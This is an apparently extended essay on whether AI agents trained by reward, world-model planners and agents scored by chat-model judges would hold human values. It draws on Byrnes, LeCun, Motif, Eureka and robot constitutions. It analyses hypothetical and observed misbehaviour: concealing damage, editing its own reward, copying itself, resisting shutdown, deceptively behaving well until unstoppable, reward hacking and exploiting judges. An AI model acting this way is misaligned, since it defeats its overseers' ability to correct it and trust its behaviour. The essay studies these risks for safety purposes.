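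An invented example shows why simple penalties don't produce honesty. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 for each parcel, with γ = 0.99, and it breaks a vase on the way. Stopping to report the damage delays the delivery by ten steps, which reduces the value of the reward to 0.99^10, or about 0.904. The robot learns to carry on. Its developer adds a penalty of 1 whenever someone finds damage that the robot didn't report. If the chance of discovery is q, and we ignore the delay before anyone finds the vase, then

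value of concealing = 1 − q

value of reporting ≈ 0.904

Hiding the pieces earns the robot more reward on average whenever the chance of discovery is below about 9.6%. With a penalty of 10, that threshold drops to about 1%, but the robot also gains more from hiding them. The developer wanted the robot to dislike deception, but it learned to dislike being caught instead. Byrnes expects the same to happen with most well-meant rules, because these algorithms search for whatever earns the reward.

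An agent can go wrong even if its reward function is good. Its critic helps to score a new plan before any reward has arrived, and the critic's estimate can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes compares this to a person who refuses an addictive drug. The drug would be rewarding, but the person rejects it in advance because of their learned values, and some addicts even take medicines that stop the drug from being rewarding. Although we admire this in people, a developer who relies on reward to correct an agent should worry about it, because the agent might likewise decide to change its own reward function. Reward corrects ordinary mistakes once it arrives, but there may be no later chance to correct an agent that has copied itself elsewhere or edited its reward function.

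### What Byrnes says is wrong with the Silver and Sutton plan

Byrnes looks for ways an agent could exploit the rewards in their examples. An agent rewarded for the user's recorded steps could attach the step counter to a paint shaker. It could also force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching the agent off. A tutor with five years to improve a student's Spanish result could gather money and make copies of itself in case they prove useful, or bribe the examiner. If the reward includes the user's approval, the agent has a reason to pressure the user into approving.

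These examples sound absurd because no existing health app could do such things. Weak agents earn the reward by roughly the intended means because they lack better options. Some do find loopholes, like the boat in the racing game *CoastRunners* that circled endlessly to collect points, but the developer can turn the agent off and change the reward. Byrnes agrees that such corrections work well and will keep working for some time. He expects them to fail when an agent can foresee them and plan around them, for instance by behaving well until people can no longer stop it.

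Silver and Sutton might answer that a reward function would deal with the step counter problem by adapting to its user. Byrnes considers this version too. He imagines a user with two large buttons, marked "good" and "bad", and a system that learns from them how to weight 100 measurements. In the equation above, the system uses this feedback to choose the best available w. But that doesn't help if a powerful agent would do something terrible for every possible w, a set of options Byrnes calls a "100-dimensional snake pit".

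He hasn't shown that every reward function in the space is bad. One built from a large neural network could represent far more than a weighted sum of 100 numbers, perhaps including whether the user would approve if they understood what the agent had done. His criticism does show that adaptability alone is not enough. Someone also has to explain why the space contains a good reward function and why feedback would lead to it before the agent learned to control the feedback. Silver and Sutton sketch one possible approach and say it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

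Shortening the agent's horizon would make many of the worst plans pointless. An agent rewarded for the next hour of exercise has little use for a five-year scheme to gain money. But long-term planning is one of the main advantages that Silver and Sutton claim for their approach, so developers would give up much of what they hoped to gain.

### Could an agent adapt to human distress?

In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver responds to the old worry about an AI that turns the world into paperclips. He says that if the system's overall goal is human well-being and it can read people's signals of distress and happiness, it will detect that too many paperclips are making people unhappy and change what it optimises. He adds that much research remains to be done.

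This reply challenges the fifth premise by proposing a source of decent behaviour that a programmer doesn't have to spell out. It answers the worry that an agent would be stuck forever pursuing one badly chosen number, but it doesn't refute the premise, because a distress signal is another measurement. The agent can raise its reward by removing the cause of distress or by changing how people express it, and sedating people might be easier than solving their problems. Silver says that the system's goal *is* human well-being, which assumes that someone has already found the reward function Byrnes is asking for.

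A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway before they can reach extreme capabilities, in which case commercial pressure would produce the missing method. Customers do have little use for an agent that cheats on its training tasks. Byrnes answers that companies can train away flagrant lying and cheating with ordinary feedback. Such training makes a product work, but it doesn't show how the agent would behave when it could cheat unobserved and with much more at stake. Commercial pressure is therefore some reason to expect progress, but mostly on the failures that customers and developers can see.

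### Cooperation learned among many agents

Agents that live together might learn decency without anyone writing it into the reward function, since people learn much of their cooperation by living together. This is an objection to the fourth premise, or at least to the idea that selfish reward leads to selfish motives.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) describes two games played by agents that learned only from reward. In one, two agents collected apples and could fire a beam that briefly removed the other from play. They mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful and fired more often when apples were scarce. In the other, two wolves hunted prey and earned more if both were close by at the capture. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in the apple game and more cooperative in the hunting game, because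 greater ability helped them find whichever behaviour the game rewarded.

A standard calculation explains why such cooperation is fragile. Suppose an agent gets 3 per round while it and its partner cooperate. If it betrays the partner it gets 5 once, and then 1 per round as the partner retaliates. Cooperation pays when

3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ·1/(1 − γ)

which means that γ must be at least 0.5. If the partner can retaliate only weakly, so that the agent still gets 2.9 per round, γ must be at least 0.95. If the agent would get 3 or more after the betrayal, cooperation never pays. An agent that learned to cooperate with equals would have no reason in this calculation to go on cooperating with people who had become much weaker than it was.

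Byrnes thinks it is a mistake to assume that the agents would still form a lasting habit of cooperation that they don't recalculate for each new partner. In his view, an agent that cooperates in the 95% of situations where this serves its interests won't necessarily cooperate in the other 5%. A simple agent with fixed habits might, but one that plans each action with a world model can tell the two kinds of situation apart. Cooperation among agents is therefore a weak answer to the fourth premise. It also doesn't pass on a chat model's values unless chat models are among the partners.

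### Copying human social drives

The most promising reply accepts the first four premises and tries to make the fifth false. Human brains also learn from reward, and most people care about others. Byrnes infers that something in the brain's reward function makes kindness and fitting in feel worthwhile in themselves. If researchers understood that part of the function, they could write something similar for an AI. Byrnes is working on this problem and thinks a solution probably exists, though he has no plan he trusts.

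Simple versions already exist. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues gave agents a reward based on an economic model of fairness:

uᵢ = rᵢ − a·(average shortfall behind others) − b·(average lead over others)

Here rᵢ is what agent i earns for itself, a sets how much it dislikes having less than others, and b how much it dislikes having more. In a game where someone had to clean a river so that apples would grow for everyone, the dislike of having more led agents to do their share of the cleaning. In another game, agents could ruin an orchard by overpicking, and the dislike of having less helped by leading them to punish those who took too much.

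A few extra terms in a reward function can produce cooperation that ordinary selfish rewards don't. But these terms depend on measured quantities. An agent that dislikes having less than others can also close the gap by making them poorer, and one that dislikes having more could distort the measurement of what it has.

Byrnes suspects that human social drives avoid this because they depend on what a person is thinking as well as what they do. Someone can feel guilty about a plan before carrying it out, even with no risk of discovery. An artificial version would need some way to read the agent's thoughts and feed the result into its reward. Human brains show that this is possible in principle, so the fifth premise still holds, but only because nobody yet knows how to do it.

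This route could let developers pass on values through examples again, even to an agent that started from random weights, though Byrnes doesn't discuss this. His third premise, that an agent learns only facts from watching people, applies to agents without social drives. By his own account, a person with such drives who sees Ahmed in the queue also picks up some motivation, especially if they admire him. An agent with a similar drive might come to value honesty because it admired honest people, or an honest chat model. Developers would first have to get the drive right, including whom the agent looks up to, and copying it too faithfully could also bring envy and a hunger for status.

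### The dispute over how far imitation can go

Other critics question Byrnes's claim that superintelligence has to come from ruthless pursuit of outcomes. In his 2026 post, he argues that language models can't go far beyond human knowledge because they get nearly all their competence from imitation. He expects that either a different kind of system will eventually overtake them, or developers will change them until they too depend on pursuing outcomes. In both cases, he expects the resulting AI to be ruthless by default.

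A commenter on the post replies that people invent things, so a model that imitated people well enough would too. People invent things by pursuing goals, but their social instincts keep most of them from becoming ruthless, and imitation might capture both. The commenter adds that a language model trained further with heavy reinforcement learning might become good at pursuing goals while keeping goals that resemble ours.

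Byrnes responds by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He asks whether they would have built new sciences by the time someone opened it. They would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks that if they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would pile up, and if they kept what worked, selection by results would gradually replace the influence of human text. He also thinks language models are good at imitating a person who knows a subject but bad at imitating the process by which a person learns one.

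The commenter has found a gap in Byrnes's argument, because selecting ideas that work is different from selecting motives that earn reward. A scientist can discard a failed theory without becoming less honest, and a community of honest imitators might do the same. Byrnes gives reasons to fear that the two kinds of selection will merge over a long enough time, but he hasn't shown that they must. Even the commenter thinks that developers who add enough reinforcement learning would probably create ruthless agents by accident.

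This objection applies to the first premise, which treats imitation and the pursuit of outcomes as separate explanations. It doesn't affect the argument about an agent trained only by reward. If the commenter is right, developers may have less need to build such an agent.

### LaCroix on language and alignment

The philosopher Travis LaCroix, in *The Linguistic Blindspot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), argues that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment. A reward can train an agent for situations that its designer foresaw. When circumstances change, people need to tell the agent what they now want, correct misunderstandings and explain exceptions, and they can't do this in general with a fixed set of signals.

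His claim supports the case for a reset if the agent has no language. A dog or a small child who doesn't yet speak can live well with people, but we don't trust either with decisions about unfamiliar matters. Silver and Sutton mention dogs as animals that learn entirely from experience, with people as part of that experience. But thousands of years of breeding have also shaped dogs' drives, so dogs don't show that reward from the surroundings would be enough for an agent without such drives.

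Giving such an agent language would remove LaCroix's obstacle, but Byrnes's argument would still apply. An agent that talked fluently with its users would understand their wishes much better, but by the third premise, understanding those wishes would not make it want to fulfil them. Its reward function would have to make it care about what they told it. The superlearner that Huang and Lin describe would pose an additional difficulty, because a language that agents invented among themselves would have no established translation into ours. People would have to teach it a human language or learn its language before they could explain a constitution to it.

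## World models that plan against a cost function

A developer can also keep a system's knowledge and its goals in separate parts. A world model learns to predict outcomes, often by training on video, and a cost function gives each one a number. A planner then searches for the actions with the cheapest predicted outcome:

a* = argmin C(P(z, a₁ … a_T))

z describes the present situation, a₁ … a_T is a possible sequence of T actions, P is the situation the world model predicts will follow, and C is the cost of that situation. "Argmin" picks the sequence that makes C smallest. The system usually carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again.

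A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so this design resembles that of reward-trained agents that plan with a world model. But here the world model can learn without any reward, and developers can change the cost without retraining the model.

Suppose a kitchen robot has to carry a pan of soup to a table, and its world model makes the predictions in the first two columns of figures.

| Plan | Time | Soup spilled | Cost A: time | Cost B: time + 5 × spill |
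|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across, fast | 4 s | 30 ml | **4** | 154 |
| Straight across, slowly | 9 s | 2 ml | 9 | 19 |
| Slowly, around the chairs | 15 s | 0 ml | 15 | **15** |

The robot's predictions are the same in each case, but its choice depends on the cost function. It hurries and spills the soup under cost A, and goes around the chairs under cost B. If the developer lowers the multiplier from 5 to 1, the costs become 34, 11 and 15, and the robot goes straight across slowly.

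### LeCun's proposal and AMI Labs

The best-known plan for a complete system of this kind comes from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) asked how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals, and proposed that they learn mainly by prediction. In slides for a talk that spring, LeCun (2022) estimated that a reward gives a learner a few bits of information on some samples, while predicting video frames gives it millions of bits per sample.

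Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes the cost as having two parts:

C = intrinsic cost + critic's estimate

The intrinsic cost measures immediate "discomfort", such as damage to the machine or a breach of a built-in rule. Developers hard-wire it, so training can't change it. The critic is a trainable network that predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. The system's ultimate goal is to keep the intrinsic cost low over the long run.

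LeCun has since used the term "guardrail objectives" for costs meant to keep behaviour safe whatever the task is. A developer could add a guardrail to the total cost, as cost B does with spilled soup, but then a big enough saving in time can outweigh it. The developer could instead make the guardrail a constraint, for example by having the robot find the fastest plan with a predicted spill of no more than 5 ml. The robot would then go straight across slowly, and no saving in time could justify a bigger predicted spill.

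LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). On its website, AMI Labs promises "controllable and safe" systems that plan "subject to safety guardrails", but it has no product yet that would test this. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says the company is starting with fundamental research, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. In September its head of world models would say only that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

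LeCun told Wired that language models are becoming "really good at generating code" and will probably become more useful, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. But he doesn't think they will lead to human-level intelligence. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still describing them as a dead end at a conference in July.

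### What these systems can do

LeCun's preferred world model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns a video into a representation, a large set of numbers. During training, researchers hide part of the video, and a second network, the predictor, learns to predict the representation of the hidden part from the visible part. Because it predicts representations instead of pixels, it doesn't have to guess the position of every leaf on a tree. If the encoder gave every video the same representation, the predictions would be perfect but useless, so researchers add extra terms to the training objective or use other safeguards to prevent this collapse.

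In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta trained such a model on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings in which people remotely controlled a robot arm. From these recordings, the predictor learned what each movement of the arm leads to. The researchers used no labels for the task, the reward or whether the attempt succeeded.

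To give the robot a goal, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The cost is the distance between the predicted representation and the photograph's:

C = ‖P(z, s, a₁ … a_T) − z_goal‖₁

Here s is the arm's position, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of numbers. The planner tries 800 random candidates, keeps the best ones, samples new candidates around them, and repeats this ten times, which takes 16 seconds per movement.

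Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two labs that had contributed no training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. A rival model trained by imitation succeeded in 15% and 10%. The samples were small, with ten trials per task in each lab, and the researchers had to try several camera positions to find one that worked well. They also had to break up the task by giving the system photographs of two intermediate stages as well as the final one.

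Two successors have improved on parts of this. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley et al., 2026) increases the number of training images from 1 million to 142 million, doubles the size of the largest model, and reports a 20% improvement in the success rate for grasping. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver et al., 2026), a collaboration between AMI Labs and several universities, stacks world models in levels. The upper levels predict further ahead and set targets for the lower ones. In a simulated maze, three levels raised a four-legged robot's success rate from 18% to 73%.

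In an experiment much like the soup example, Zhang and colleagues kept the world model and the planner fixed and changed only the representation in which the cost measures distance to the goal. In every multilevel model they tested in the maze, at least one of the new costs raised the success rate. Developers therefore have commercial reasons to keep working on the cost function, although this work improves the robot's competence and has nothing to do with its values.

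In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft. The agent learns a policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model's predictions, without interacting with the real game, and does not search for a plan before each action. The policy starts by imitating the players, and a KL penalty keeps it near that starting point. Hafner and colleagues also block information about the current task from reaching the world model, so that the task can affect its predictions only through actions.

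Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds, which take an experienced player about 20 minutes, in 0.7% of hour-long games. It made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in 29% of games, compared with 11% for an agent built from Gemma 3, a vision-language model with far more pretraining. Dreamer 4's reliance on human data was a choice, since the previous version had not needed any to collect diamonds. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the earlier version learned by playing the game itself.

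Some of the newest world models generate scenes for people to explore and have no goals of their own. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that produces up to a minute of video while a user controls the camera. World Labs also expects such models to help robots plan.

| System | Human-made data | Language | Who or what sets the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Over 1 million hours of video; under 62 hours of robot control | None in pretraining or planning | A person, with photographs |
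| H-JEPA | Real-robot recordings in one test; recorded runs in simulators in the rest | None | The experimenter, with a target image |
| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours of gameplay | None; each task has a code number | Researchers, who chose 20 tasks and took rewards from events logged in the recordings |
| Atlas | Text, images, video and 3D | Part of the training data | No goal; users supply text, images or video |

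The lack of language may be temporary. Both Assran and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues describe specifying goals in words as a next step, and *JEPA-VLA* (2026) already uses V-JEPA 2's encoder in a robot model that follows written instructions.

### A place for values

V-JEPA 2, H-JEPA and Dreamer 4 use no weights from chat models, and they contain no assistant character for post-training to select. Internet video shows people being careful, cruel and kind, and V-JEPA 2 can often predict what someone in a kitchen will do next. But this knowledge doesn't give the robot a motive, because its actions depend on the cost function. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that in a language model the policy and the world model are the same network. What the network learns about the world can therefore change how it acts, which is why the Pangolin experiment worked.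 Separating the policy from the world model prevents knowledge from affecting behavior in this way.

Dreamer 4 is a partial exception because its policy starts by imitating players. If the players had always avoided some kind of harm, the agent would start with that habit, and the KL penalty would help preserve it. A developer could choose demonstrations to instill such habits, much as Chen and colleagues taught robots to back away from dangerous tasks. The habits would match a chat model's values only if someone had chosen the demonstrations with that aim.

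Developers can specify values more directly in a cost function than by training a chat model. A value that a chat model learned in conversation may fail when the model works as an agent, as Anthropic found with blackmail. A planner, by contrast, applies its cost function to every plan it considers, even in unfamiliar situations. Developers can also inspect the function's terms and change them in an afternoon. These advantages are the best case for LeCun's view that such systems would be controllable.

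But designers can leave values out of the cost function. In V-JEPA 2 and H-JEPA, the cost includes the distance to the goal but no guardrail. Assran and colleagues do limit each movement to about 13 cm, but they do so because larger movements are rare in the training data and the model predicts them badly. An explicit guardrail is also easy to remove. Anyone with the code can delete a term from a cost function, whereas removing a value from a chat model's weights takes further training. AMI Labs plans to release much of its code.

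### Whether the cost would control the system

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes accepts that LeCun's design might lead to AI that is controllable and even kind, but only if someone solves a hard technical problem in the intrinsic cost. This is the same problem as writing a decent reward function, though LeCun's design makes it easier to see that the function is missing.

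The soup example assumed a measurement of spilled soup, but a real planner has only the world model's predicted representation. In V-JEPA 2 that is a 16 × 16 grid with 1,408 numbers at each position, or about 360,000 numbers, and none of them stands for soup or injury. A developer can hard-wire a cost for a simple signal such as battery level or the force on an arm. To hard-wire "do no harm", they would first have to train another network to recognise harm in those numbers. The supposedly fixed intrinsic cost would then depend on a learned network, which would be prone to the usual errors in unfamiliar situations.

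The model may not even contain the information a guardrail needs. A JEPA model tends to discard whatever it can't predict, which is supposed to be its strength. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the system controlled one dot while a second dot moved independently and occasionally jumped to a random position. The model's upper levels retained information about the first dot but largely lost it for the second. A person wandering through a room is similarly hard to predict, so a long-range plan might not account for them. A guardrail could use the lowest level, which keeps more detail, but that level plans only a short way ahead.

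When trained on varied recordings of real robots, a single-level model represented the background but not the robot. Its planning score fell to zero and stayed there until the researchers also trained it to infer which action had occurred between two frames. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) finds that JEPA world models, including officially released ones, can fail to capture velocity, which any rule against hitting people hard would need. Separating pose from motion fixes this and improves planning. Developers had a reason to look for both flaws because they made the systems worse at their tasks. But if a representation left out only what a guardrail needs, the robot's success rate wouldn't fall and the omission could go unnoticed.

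A planner also tends to choose plans whose outcomes its world model wrongly predicts to be good. Suppose the soup robot considers throwing the pan. If nobody throws soup in the training videos, the world model might predict that the pan arrives in one second with nothing spilled. The robot would then choose that plan under either cost A or cost B. Comparing more plans makes this worse. Suppose every plan has a true cost of 10, and the predicted costs have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest predicted cost will average about 8.5 among 10 plans and about 6.8 among 1,000, but the chosen plan's true cost will still be 10.

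The builders of these systems already guard against such errors, for example with the 13 cm limit in V-JEPA 2. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's world model on an even sample of the recordings, without favouring clips in which players succeeded, to avoid what they call "optimistic generations". An older Minecraft model filled in large structures after a player had placed only a few blocks, so an agent trained inside it could learn that a few blocks are enough to build a wall.

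Frequent replanning helps as well. In one test of V-JEPA 2, the cost was lowest for a movement about half as long as the correct one, an error that does little damage if the robot looks again and takes another step. Replanning would not help after the robot had thrown the pan. The other protections keep the system close to what people did in the recordings, and a developer who wants superhuman plans will be tempted to loosen them.

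The critic weakens the fixed cost in a different way. Suppose a situation costs 1 at every step indefinitely, with a discount of 0.99 per step, and the planner looks ahead ten steps. The intrinsic cost of those steps makes up

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

of the total, and the critic's estimate supplies the other 90.4%. Most of the score would come from the part that training can change. If the critic wrongly treats some new situation as harmless, the intrinsic cost will correct it only after the system has got there. A system might also avoid the experience that would correct its critic, like the person in Byrnes's example who refuses an addictive drug.

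Looking 100 steps ahead would raise the fixed cost's share to 63%, but Assran and colleagues warn that prediction errors build up over longer plans and that the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. V-JEPA 2 has no critic, so nothing learned can drift away from its goal during use. However, for a task as long as moving a cup, it needs a person to supply photographs of the intermediate stages.

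## Language models as judges and designers of later systems

A reward-trained agent gets its goal from a reward function, and a planner gets its goal from a cost function. Instead of writing these functions themselves, developers can have a chat model score the agent's behaviour or write the program that does the scoring. The resulting agent learns to do whatever the chat model scored highly, even though it has none of the chat model's weights and doesn't imitate its text. Chat models could also influence the new kind of system earlier, by doing some of the research that produces it.

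### From a chat model's preferences to an agent's reward

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used a chat model's preferences to train an agent to play NetHack, a difficult dungeon game. Language models learn from the large amount of human writing on the subject that a key might open a door, which is information an agent learning from scratch lacks.

NetHack shows a short message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." The researchers used these messages as follows:

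1. They took pairs of messages from recorded games and asked the chat version of Llama 2, with 70 billion weights, which of the two it preferred. It could also choose neither.
2. They trained a small network to give each message a score r that would reproduce those choices.
3. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning to collect high-scoring messages.

The small network treats the probability that the chat model prefers message 1 to message 2 as

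e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

If opening a door scores 2 and bumping into a wall scores 0, the network predicts that the chat model will prefer opening the door 88% of the time. The researchers also reduced a message's score each time it reappeared in the same game, so the agent couldn't keep gaining reward by repeating one event.

The chat model is used only before the agent starts training, and it never chooses a move. By the time the agent plays, the chat model's judgments exist only as the weights of the small scoring network.

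The agent trained on these scores alone got more points in the game than an agent trained on the points. It also stayed alive longer, gained more experience and was less likely to kill its pet, while the agent trained on points rushed down into the dungeon, where the monsters are stronger. Llama 2's developers had trained it on human preferences, so that training may have influenced an agent that can't hold a conversation. Sparing the pet could also just be good strategy, since pets help the player fight.

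Telling Llama 2 to prefer agents that engage in combat produced an agent that killed 150% more monsters, and telling the same model to prefer gold produced one that collected 106% more gold. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore set the agent's main goal, while the chat model's values determine whatever the prompt doesn't mention.

One task rewarded the agent for finding the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. An agent trained on both this reward and the chat model's scores succeeded about 30% of the time, but it almost never left the first level. It had learned to wait for a particular mould, kill it and eat it, which made the agent hallucinate. If a nearby monster then looked like the oracle, the software counted the task as complete. The chat model's scores had taught the agent to survive long enough to use this trick, which an agent trained on the task reward alone never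 found.

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because two rewards that cause no trouble separately produced bad behaviour together. When they reworded the prompt without really changing its meaning, the agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. A developer could not have told from the two prompts which one would produce the cheat.

### Reward functions written as code

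A chat model can also write the reward function itself. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of a robot task and a simulator's source code, and asked it for a reward function in Python. GPT-4 wrote 16 versions. The researchers trained agents on these versions, measured how well the agents did the task, and gave GPT-4 the best version along with statistics from its training. GPT-4 then wrote 16 revisions. Each search lasted five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task.

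The final reward functions beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. A simulated robot hand trained with them learned to spin a pen. Developers have good reason to want such help. Ma and colleagues cite a survey of people who work on reinforcement learning in which 92% designed rewards by trial and error and 89% said the results were suboptimal.

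People can read code, which is an advantage, but they have to read it carefully. One example that Ma and colleagues print rewards an agent for turning an object to a target position. It includes a penalty for turning the object too fast. When the speed ω is above 0.5, the program subtracts

0.2 · exp(−5(ω − 0.5))

The penalty is about 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 and about 0.001 at 1.5. An agent could therefore avoid nearly all the penalty by turning the object faster. The search would remove this mistake only if it made the agent worse at the task or if GPT-4 detected it in the statistics. An error in a term meant to protect people could survive in the same way.

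A separate fitness function supplied with the tasks, not GPT-4, determined what counted as success. On 20 of the 29 tasks, it recorded only whether the agent had succeeded. GPT-4 could add a term for gentleness or caution, but the search would keep a version with that term only if its agent scored at least as well as the others.

Ma and colleagues also tried a version in which people described the changes they wanted in words, and GPT-4 revised the code. A written value could shape an agent without language in this way. A developer could ask for a robot that never hides damage, and a chat model would turn the request into a program of measurements and penalties. The agent would never need to understand the request, though the program would have the usual weaknesses of a hand-written reward function.

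### Robot constitutions

A developer can have a language model apply rules written in ordinary language instead of turning the rules into code. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) put constitutions for robots in the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They asked Gemini whether each instruction that a robot might receive violated the constitution.

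A language model wrote many of these constitutions too. The researchers started with ordinary photographs of homes and offices, and had an image generator add a hazard, such as a small child or a chainsaw. Gemini then wrote rules to prevent an accident in the new scene, for example "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". The researchers used a further process to find situations where a rule would give a bad result and amend the rule to cover them.

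To test the constitutions, the team built the ASIMOV benchmark from the edited photographs, hospital injury reports and moral dilemmas. The score is the share of answers that match human judgments about which instructions are undesirable, so guessing gives about 50%. The team also ran the benchmark with a prompt that told Gemini to treat good as bad and bad as good, while still strictly following any constitution it had.

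| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal score | Score with good and bad reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Nine lines from Anthropic | 559 | 86.4% | 69.8% |
| A short appeal to the idea of a good person, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 rules based on science fiction | 17,413 | 83.9% | 79.6% |
| 128 rules based on photographs, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

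In the normal test, a constitution helped only a little, because Gemini could already predict fairly well what people would object to. The reversed test better shows how much of the judgment comes from the document. The appeal to a good person did best in the normal test but lost 27.5 points in the reversed one, since it relies on the judge to know what a good person is. The longest constitution lost only 6.8 points, because a rule such as one against leaving a fenced area means much the same to a good judge and a bad one.

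This is encouraging for the survival of written values, because a detailed document can influence decisions even when the model applying it has a different outlook. However, it was an easy test, because Gemini was playing a role and the prompt that assigned the role also told it to obey the constitution. A model that really had bad values might not obey it. The score without a constitution also comes from a different question, whether the instruction was undesirable, and the reversed prompt affects answers to that question more directly.

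Sermanet and colleagues suggest giving a robot a separate "safety brain" that checks each instruction before the body carries it out. They tested this check on seven scenarios in which an attacker had already tricked the model driving a car into issuing a dangerous command. With some constitutions, the checking model classified all seven correctly. It did equally well with no constitution, as long as its prompt included an instruction to reason first and a warning about tricks. Having a second model check the first may have mattered more than the constitution, though seven cases are too few to be sure.

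The researchers used the constitution to check instructions and didn't train a robot on the results, but the step to a reward would be short. They also estimated how confident Gemini was that an instruction broke a rule. When a user's request would have meant using a knife on a hand, the figure was 92%. A developer could subtract a multiple of that probability from an agent's reward:

r = task reward − λ · P(violation)

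Here λ sets the size of the penalty for a violation. For finer control, a developer could use a rubric, a checklist on which a language model marks each item separately, and give the marks different weights when adding them up. Either method could turn a chat model's constitution into a reward for an agent that can't read it. The agent would also learn from the judge's errors. This judge made some odd ones, such as flagging the cutting of a banana because it classified the banana as a fragile item.

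### Judging actions instead of sentences

A judge can apply its values only to what it perceives and understands. NetHack gives it written descriptions of events, which it wouldn't have in a kitchen. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a second version of the benchmark, which tests models on text, pictures and video.

The best models then available from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic identified the likely injury in 92.3% of written scenarios on average. Top models were right 74% of the time when asked how a proposed action would affect the danger. Models were also less accurate at recognising risks in video than in text, by 27 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points for GPT-5.

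In another test, the researchers told each model a robot's limits, such as the heaviest object it could lift, and asked it to point to suitable objects in a picture. The models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The best models had the most trouble with questions about what a particular gripper could hold, perhaps because they had seen little training data about robot hardware.

These weaknesses would matter a great deal if a chat model judged an agent that learned from video and movement, because the chat model could have excellent values and still approve of something dangerous if it misunderstood what it saw. Training by reward can take millions of judgments, which favors cheaper judges, but these may be less reliable. Smaller versions of GPT-5 identified risks in text 5% to 20% less accurately than the full model. Motif avoided using the chat model for every judgment by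 training a small network to copy its preferences, but such a copy can add mistakes.

Newer models have replaced all of these. Jindal and colleagues found that models did better when they had more time to reason. The researchers' own models outperformed all the others after further training on examples of reasoning about a robot's limits.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans a robot's task and hands the movements to a second model. ER 2 can also stop the robot if someone comes too close. A new benchmark tests whether ER 2 refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when it is unsure. Parada calls ER 2 the company's safest robotics model so far at following safety constraints. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), it is based on Gemini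 3.5 Flash, so the model directing the robot is descended from a language model.

A developer could in principle replace the movement model with a different kind of system and keep the language model in charge, but the language model would have to understand what the new system was about to do. If the new system were a world model that predicts video, the language model could view the predicted video. A JEPA planner predicts only sets of numbers, so the language model would have to wait for the robot to move, or someone would have to train another network to translate the numbers.

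### Training hard against a judge

A judge that works well as an adviser may fail as a source of reward. Training reinforces whatever gets a high score, which will include some behaviour that the judge has scored wrongly, and harder training produces more of that behaviour.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an untrained agent behaves in three ways:

- In about 90% of attempts it does nothing useful. This has a true value of 0, and the judge scores it 0.
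- In 10% it does the task properly, which has a true value of 1 and gets a score of 1.
- In one attempt in a million it does something harmful that looks wonderful to the judge. The true value is −1, but the score is 2.

If training also includes the usual penalty for drift, the best-scoring agent again multiplies the starting probability of each behaviour by exp(score/β).

| β | Average score from the judge | Average true value |
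|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 1.18 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | −1.00 |

At first, the judge's scores and the true value rise together, because the agent is mostly learning to do the task properly. Then the agent learns to exploit the judge's rare mistake, and the scores keep rising while the true value collapses. A developer who watched only the scores would think the last agent was the best.

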